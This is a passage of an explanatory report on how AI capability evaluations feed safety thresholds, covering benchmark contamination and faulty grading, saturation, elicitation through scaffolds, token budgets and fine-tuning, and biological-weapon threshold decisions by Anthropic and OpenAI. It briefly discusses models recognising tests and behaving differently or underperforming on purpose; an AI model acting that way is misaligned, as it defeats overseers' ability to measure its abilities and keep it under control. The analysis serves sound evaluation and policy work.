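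To check the grading, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

To check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns trying to get three other models to recall the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a setting, recalled from the software's release notes, that the tests required but the task did not mention.

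Probing a model's memory this way doesn't require access to its training data. It shows that the model has seen a task, but not how much that raised its score. A model may also have learned from a task it can't recite.

Leaked tasks raise the score, while flawed tasks lower it. The flawed tasks found in the audit make up about 82 of the test's 500. If no correct solution could pass them, a model with no leaked knowledge could score at most 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slowdown might therefore have come from the test rather than the models, and a score well above 84% could have been a sign of leaked knowledge.

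OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, as a replacement. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, at least ten percentage points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

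### False alarms and dismissed alarms

Anthropic was using part of SWE-bench Verified as a trigger for added protections in the month that OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company tested the model on 45 tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour. To cross the threshold, the model had to solve more than half of them (22.5) on average over ten trials. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. Anthropic had already put in place the protections that crossing the threshold would require, so the result had little practical effect.

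If a rule did depend on it, a gap of 1.26 tasks would be too small to be conclusive. The table uses four hypothetical cases to show how leaks and faulty grading could affect the same trigger. "Ability" means the share of fairly graded tasks that the model can solve without leaked knowledge.

| Condition of the 45 tasks | Model's ability | Expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 44% | 20 | Correctly not triggered |
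| Solutions to 6 typical tasks leaked | 44% | 23.3 | False alarm |
| 10 tasks reject correct solutions | 60% | 21 | Miss |
| 10 tasks reject correct solutions, but the expected fixes for 4 of them leaked | 60% | 25 | Triggered, with the leaks hiding the faults |

Contamination alone makes false alarms more likely, which are burdensome but safer than misses. It can also lead to misses if people come to expect inflated scores and raise the trigger to compensate. Suppose several harmless models score 55% because of leaks, and policymakers respond by raising the trigger to 65%. A later model that scores 60% with no leaks would then avoid the safeguards, although it would have met the original trigger.

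A company can also dismiss a true alarm by citing a general suspicion of contamination, which always sounds plausible because leaks are so common. Suppose a model solves 27 of the 45 tasks, or 60%, and the company blames leaks. Leaks must then account for the whole difference between that score and the 50% trigger. If a share L of the tasks leaked, and the model recalls all of those solutions but would otherwise have solved half of the tasks, its score is L + (1 − L)/2. This equals 60% when L is 20%, or nine tasks. If the leaks covered only tasks that the model would have failed, five would be enough.

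People can then test the company's objection by probing the model's memory of each task, removing the most suspicious tasks and checking whether the model still solves more than half of the rest. They can also write new tasks. If the company can't identify close to five leaked tasks, the alarm should stand. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that contamination accounts for part of the gains on the tests they studied, but they warn against using their findings to "debunk" AI capabilities.

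### When every model passes

Even a test that hasn't leaked can become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language tests. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, and defined a saturation index as exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small enough to be noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated.

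That count depends heavily on one convention. To keep a few huge tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 76% on a test of 500 questions. The saturation index is 0.85 under their convention, which is classed as high, but 0.02 if all 500 questions are used. When they used the full number of questions for every test in their data, the tests stayed in a similar order, but only 18% remained in the same category. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated is more useful than the count.

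A leaderboard also has a different purpose from a policy trigger, which has to separate dangerous models from harmless ones rather than rank the best models. If the five best models all score about 30% on a test that a dangerous model would pass, the test is useless for ranking them but can still help to rule out the danger. It can no longer do so once harmless models pass it too.

Suppose experts think a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. When the test is new, harmless models pass it only 5% of the time, so a failure lowers the chance of danger to about 0.3%. Two years later, harmless models pass it 90% of the time, so a pass raises the chance from 20% to only 22%. A failure would still be reassuring, but capable models rarely fail.

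By February 2026, several kinds of test had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6. It had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, and Anthropic said these could therefore no longer help to show that the model was below the company's next capability threshold. It had also passed all six short biology tasks in one set for the first time. According to the forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, it solved nearly all of the hacking challenges in Cybench when given 30 tries at each. The post quotes Anthropic as saying that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

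Under a rule-out standard, a saturated test leaves the rule in effect for every new model unless the developer finds other evidence. If a rule instead requires proof that a model is dangerous, the developer can correctly object that passing an easy test proves very little, even if the model is dangerous.

### The last hard questions

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as AI models improve, easy questions stop contributing and a test's useful information ends up in a few difficult ones. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI models, and less informative the more it has leaked. Writing replacements takes experts who know the subject deeply and understand how AI models fail, and Esposito and Zhang assume that a question's cost rises ever more steeply with its difficulty.

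The argument about information seems right. If all the leading models answer the same 90 of a test's 100 questions correctly, only the other ten can separate them, and a single leak among those ten matters a great deal. But some questions remain unsolved because they are impossible to answer correctly. OpenAI found serious flaws in more than half of the tasks it audited after models repeatedly failed them. If six of the last ten questions are broken, no model can reach 95% through skill, and a policy trigger set at that score will never take effect.

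The evidence on cost is weaker. Esposito and Zhang use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts to train and evaluate AI models. The pay premium over people's main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that the skills needed are scarce, but it doesn't show what a good test question costs or that the cost is accelerating. AI may also make some of the work cheaper. In its second audit, OpenAI used AI agents to inspect tasks and found that models now make flaws easier to detect. But SWE-bench Pro went from hard to nearly exhausted in eight months, so anyone who maintains such a trigger should expect to pay for new questions repeatedly.

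### Secret tests, new questions and outside custody

Keeping the questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks, but a secret test can still become too easy as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, though only four of their 60 tests were private. Their result is a reason not to rely on secrecy to keep a test hard, but it is not evidence that secrecy fails to prevent contamination.

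Secrecy also makes a test's mistakes harder to find. Outsiders can inspect SWE-bench Verified, and the research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If a regulator had kept the test's 500 tasks secret, the engineers who found the faulty grading might never have seen them. A company bound by a secret test has to trust that its score reflects its model and not a bad question.

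Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the current questions secret while publishing everything about how the test works, including who wrote the questions, how the testers checked for contamination and when they will retire a question. They also want an institution independent of the AI companies to run the test, since a company that controls it can favour tasks that suit its own models. This seems the best arrangement for a threshold, provided outside reviewers can read the secret questions under confidentiality. The institution could also publish each question after retiring it, so that mistakes eventually come to light. Zhang and colleagues similarly promised to release their arithmetic problems once three unrelated open models scored 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first.

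Having an independent party hold the test does not fully prevent leaks, because testing a model on its developer's servers means sending the developer the questions. Zhang and colleagues relied on their belief that companies do not usually train on such material, and held back some problems in case the others leaked anyway. A regulator would need a binding promise from the developer not to train on the questions, and a similar reserve to check whether the developer had kept that promise.

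New questions can also change what a score means. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Based on seven models with results on both versions, the best estimate was that an eightfold difference between two models' horizons on the old version corresponds to about a 12-fold difference on the new one. A policy threshold carried over unchanged could therefore take effect earlier or later than intended.

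Correcting for this requires running many of the same models on both versions. Based on two such comparisons, Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of the scale would take about 23 to 31 models, though fewer might be enough if testers chose models from across the whole range of scores. A regulator should therefore start running the new version well before the old one is saturated, while it can still use the old scores to find the equivalent new ones.

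## How the effort put into testing changes the result

Even when a test's questions are sound and secret, the result shows only what a model did with the instructions, tools and time that testers gave it. Success without luck or leaked answers shows that the model has the ability, but failure may mean only that the testers did not bring it out. The result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and testers raise that bound through elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance.

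Measured ability depends on the effort put into testing as well as on the model. Let S(m, e) be the score of model m under setup e, which covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts, computation and any further training. Let A(m, B) be the highest score that someone could get from the model with budget B, which includes money, skill and data. Then S(m, e) ≤ A(m, B) for every setup e within that budget. A test measures S for one setup, but the danger of misuse depends on A for the budget of the attackers in question.

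Proving that a model's ability is low would mean trying every affordable setup. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best one. It cites a test of hacking skill on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. When researchers on the Naptime project gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71%, and 100% with several attempts. Anyone who had ruled out the ability based on the first score would have been wrong.

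Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests can, in principle, rule out misuse by people. Human attackers can use only the abilities they manage to elicit, so if testers are better at eliciting abilities and still fail to find a dangerous one, the attackers should fail too. The testers' advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also gives no protection against an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

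Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, searched more than 2,700 transcripts for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though a few noticed the test and acted differently.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolding

The easiest way for testers to improve a model's performance is to write a better prompt, for example by telling the model to reason step by step. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep track of its progress and act repeatedly.

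Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested how much the scaffold affects performance on the same tasks. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general office-style work such as browsing the web and reading files. The simplest of the three scaffolds had the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before it started.

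On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only six points. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also came with different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

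METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no effect on the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 when it compared METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When METR resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

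These findings are compatible because METR compared only good scaffolds. A poor setup can hide much of a model's ability, but switching from one competent scaffold to another may reveal little more. Starace cites earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised success on a version of the same benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, but that the advantage has since shrunk. AISI could not tell whether models now depend less on scaffolding or the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

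### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when researchers at AISI raised the cap far above the usual level on five tests. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical cap and the largest one in the study.

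| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

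The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and its stated spread of 11 points is nearly as large as the gain. The small gains on the software tests are partly due to their large starting token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on those tests by about 25%. METR, which started at eight million tokens, found that quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the model's result. On HealthBench, even a 600-fold increase in the budget made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit.

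The token budget matters a lot in hacking tests. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a capability threshold. An attacker wouldn't need much money for this, as AISI's runs with the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

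A low cap also affects the most worrying tasks first. AISI found that the computation a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

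Raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. (AISI sets this horizon at an 80% success rate, while METR uses 50%.) A rule that took effect at eight hours would apply to these models under the larger cap but not the smaller one. The longer estimate is less certain because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May 2026. The larger cap also made the estimated trend about 60% steeper for models released over the past year.

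AISI knows that the smaller cap understates ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it keeps the cap to compare models over time, and that without it the latest models succeed too often to calculate a horizon. This is a good reason to use the cap for tracking a trend, but not for using the capped score as a trigger.

Testers can also spend computation on more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit further answers raised scores on all five tests, including by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 when they did not. So two teams that both report "repeated attempts" may have given the model very different amounts of help.

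More effort does not raise a model's score indefinitely. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well short of the goal. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest of the five models tested, levelled off at a high score, and the other three were still improving at the largest budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly finds diminishing returns and concludes that training compute still limits a model's total ability. A score that has stopped rising under several good setups is therefore evidence that the model lacks an ability, though a better setup might start it rising again.

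### Fine-tuning a model as an attacker would

The most demanding kind of effort is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Attackers can freely fine-tune an open-weight model because its developer has published the weights, so testing only the released version would miss much of the danger.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. For biology, it also trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes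 for the model to find. For hacking, it trained the model on 264 practice challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the fine-tuned model no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Hacking scores barely improved. The original model had not been refusing those tasks and mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early. None of the other methods the team tried for hacking added more than four points.

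Wallace and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this training the model did not reach High in either area.

This is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than an ordinary test is, because few attackers could have matched OpenAI's training methods at the time. But the conclusion depends partly on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. The team also acknowledges that its training dataset was small and included no real unknown software flaws, that its scaffolds were simple, and that attackers might restore the biology data OpenAI had filtered out.

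When testers fine-tune a model, they may add an ability rather than reveal one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes an already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what the model can do. A developer could argue that an ability added by the second kind of training did not belong to the model it released. For a misuse threshold, this matters less than how much the training costs. Publishing the weights gives an attacker nearly all of an ability that can be added for $1,000, but contributes little if adding it costs as much as training a new model.

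Outside testers can rarely repeat such an experiment on a closed model. AISI says that it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not use as much computation as it could and does not always build special scaffolds, so it may underestimate a model's maximum capability. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had to rely partly on what METR calls assertions from OpenAI about elicitation and other matters. METR had used a checklist of such assurances for GPT-5, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

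### Old models and missing details in published research

Regulators also draw on academic research, where weak elicitation is common and hard to spot. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

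The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and this gap was growing by about four points a year. Most papers do not state when they ran their tests, so the audit had to estimate many of the dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the existence of a gap is more certain than its size.

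The missing details are an equally serious problem for anyone who wants to use the results. Of the papers whose full text the audit could read, 18.4% gave the date of testing. Among those on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. When a regulator reads that AI fails at some dangerous task, the result may come from a cheap model from the previous year with its reasoning turned off.

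The audit did not rerun any tests, and Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a paper testing models far behind the frontier is not necessarily wrong. A better model might fail too. But when a paper doesn't report its setup, readers can't tell how informative a failure is, so such a result should carry very little weight in a decision that a model is below a threshold.

### A threshold crossed with the weights unchanged

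A model can cross a threshold after its release without any change to its weights, because the best available setup improves over time. In a hypothetical case, a rule takes effect when attackers spending $10 per attempt could complete at least 40% of a set of intrusion tasks. On the day of release, a million tokens cost $1, so testers allow ten million tokens per attempt, and the model completes 25% of the tasks.

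Suppose each doubling of the budget adds five points, close to the slope in AISI's illustration. Suppose also that token prices then fall by three-quarters over eight months, and someone publishes a scaffold that adds eight points. The table shows how these changes affect two attackers, one with $10 per attempt and one with $80.

| Time | Tokens that $10 buys | Success with $10 per attempt | Success with $80 per attempt |
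|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 million | 25% | 40% |
| Four months later | 20 million | 30% | 45% |
| Eight months later | 40 million | 35% | 50% |
| Eight months later, with the new scaffold | 40 million | 43% | 58% |

Whether the model had already met the threshold at release depends on what the threshold refers to. If it refers to the weights alone, the model had met it, because the same weights later reached 43%. But then nobody could show that a model was below a threshold, since testers can't use methods that don't exist yet. If it refers to an attacker with $10 and the methods available at the time, the model was below the threshold at release and crossed it within eight months. An attacker with $80 could have reached 40% at release, and the testers would not have known because they stopped at $10.

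A workable rule would specify both the attacker and the period, such as whether someone with $10 per attempt could reach 40% at any time before the next scheduled test. Testers can check part of this on the day of release. If they expect prices to fall by three-quarters, they can spend $40 per attempt to see what $10 will buy later. Here they would have measured 35% and known that a modest improvement in scaffolding would be enough to cross the threshold. They can't test the future scaffold, which is one reason to leave a safety margin. METR similarly based its finding of low risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on an aggressive extrapolation of the model's abilities over the following six months.

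A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make new protections necessary even if the model has not improved. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot add safeguards to the copies already released, so the relevant period has no end. The rule should also specify the exact version of a model, because a new version can need a fresh test. When AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, only the newer one completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

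### Whose effort testers should match

How hard testers try should depend on the harm that the threshold addresses. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help for novices, while Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced attackers. Testing for help to novices still takes more than a novice's skills, because one expert can remove a model's refusals or write a good scaffold and then share the result with everyone. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. When a model's weights are open, testers should therefore match the best effort that someone is likely to share.

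Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than the intelligence services of a large state. They add that such a state might find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to elicit capabilities from a model that is no better than its own experts. Testers should worry about a state's budget mainly when a model could let the state do something new or make an attack much cheaper.

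A budget also has to cover a whole campaign, since attackers can split their money between long attempts and many short ones. The attacker in the example could spend the $80 on eight $10 attempts. If each had an independent 25% chance against the chosen target, at least one would succeed 90% of the time. But if the model always solves a quarter of the tasks and never solves the rest, seven more attempts on the same target would add nothing. Testers can distinguish these cases by repeating each task and reporting its results separately.

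Needing more attempts can also make an attack easier to detect. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to remain unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

A company whose model has just crossed a threshold may make the opposite complaint, that heavy elicitation overstates what ordinary users could do. This is partly true. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the model's submissions was right, whereas a user has to pick one. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Wallace and colleagues also note that building some of their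 biology data took more expertise than a novice has.

The complaint that typical users wouldn't get the testers' results is weak when the rule concerns a few determined attackers, because the danger then depends little on what typical users can do. It is also weak when the extra effort costs $10 or consists of software that anyone can copy. It is stronger when the testers gave help that no attacker would have. A hacking test can fairly tell the model when an exploit has worked, because a real attacker could see that too. The same help would inflate the score in a test of making a pathogen, where an attacker can't check each step so easily. For thresholds about what novices can achieve, human uplift trials measure the effect more directly by comparing people working with and without a model.

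McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's ability as a curve plotted against the amount of computation used, and stating the rest of the test setup. The low end of the curve helps regulators assess misuse by people with few resources, and the high end misuse by well-funded groups. Regulators could then require different safeguards for different parts of the curve. A closed model that is dangerous only at $10,000 per attempt might need strong protection against theft and checks on its heaviest users, while one that is dangerous at $10 would need safeguards for all users.

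## Biological weapons thresholds and inconclusive tests

Uplift trials matter most for biological weapons, because the main thresholds there concern how much a model helps non-experts. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards under such a threshold without having established that its new model had crossed it. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Later tests, including a large laboratory trial, have not settled whether those models had crossed the thresholds.

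### What the thresholds say

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the policies of six member companies and finds that their thresholds share one core idea, with slight variations. A model crosses the threshold if it makes people with limited scientific expertise significantly more able to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat than they would be with other available resources. The table gives four versions as of May 2025, some of which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

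| Company | Who receives the help | Degree of help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" help them create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
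| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly" assist with scientific protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause mass casualties | None given |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material" help that lets them reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | Other public research and tools |

The Forum acknowledges that words like "significant" are ambiguous, so each developer has to judge how much help is too much. Two companies could run the same trial, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

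The choice of baseline can also change whether an increase seems significant. Suppose each new model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous one. Each release then raises the chance of success 1.5-fold over the latest public tools, which may never seem significant, but by the third release the chance is 3.4 times what it was in a fixed year before the first. The Forum gives this as a reason to fix a baseline year, though it worries that a fixed year may be too inflexible in the long term.

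Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold. Anthropic's, called CBRN-4 in 2025, was a model's ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon and count how many succeed, so they use substitutes. Knowledge tests check whether a model can answer questions that experts find difficult. In planning trials, novices write a plan with or without a model's help, and experts grade it. In laboratory trials, novices carry out harmless versions of the physical work.

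The best evidence that a model had crossed the threshold would be a laboratory trial in which novices succeeded far more often with the model than without it. Clear failure on the knowledge tests would be the best evidence that it had not, since a model can't teach novices information it lacks. Most results fall between these extremes. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence but says it is still unclear which combination would be enough.

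### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models reports knowledge tests and a planning trial, but no laboratory trial. These are the main results for Claude Opus 4, the more capable of the two models.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Match the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the older Sonnet 3.7 had been |
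| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Two long virology tasks for AI agents | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five tries |
| Four sets of laboratory research questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Planning trial with novices | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | 2.53× |

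The planning trial comes closest to the wording of the threshold. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which gives the uplift of 2.53. The group using Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

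Opus 4's result was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered it too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The small groups support that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of 13 points on both averages. If that margin is the spread between participants and each group had nine people, the true uplift could plausibly have been from about 1.7 to 3.7.

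The trial could hardly have shown that a model clearly exceeded the threshold. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect plan, scoring 100%, would have scored only four times as high, short of the 5× cut-off. Anthropic's alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also unreachable because the largest possible uplift over the control group's average was 0.75.

The other tests gave conflicting results. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the grading unreliable. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the upper cut-off once and between the lower and upper cut-offs once. Sonnet 4 scored between the cut-offs on both. Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation in that range, and the company still judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold. Anthropic considered the cut-offs in these decisions but based its judgments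 on all the evidence.

### Two precautionary decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic was bound by the rule-out standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). In a footnote, the company anticipated a "substantial period" in which models would not be demonstrably close to the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule out the risk.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced the stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for Opus 4, although the company had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had expected to need them soon ever since it tested Sonnet 3.7. It described the decision as erring on the side of caution, but its own rule left it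 little choice once it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The system card, *ChatGPT agent*, explains that OpenAI treated the agent as High for biology even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

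The agent did no better than earlier OpenAI models on 350 virology questions, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. It did better at finding obscure information, correctly answering four of ten very hard questions that depended on literature searches, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

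OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small improvements. Its earlier models had already been on the verge of High, and several minor steps could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning avoids a moving baseline, where no single release ever seems significant. A precautionary rule can rely on it even though it doesn't identify which release crossed the threshold.

An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) said releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI soon treated its next main reasoning model the same way, according to its *GPT-5* system card.

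### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Neither company had results from a large laboratory trial when it made its decision. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

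Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

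| Measure | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The interval for the main measure is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it more than 2.5-fold. One more success in the AI group would have given both groups the same number of successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

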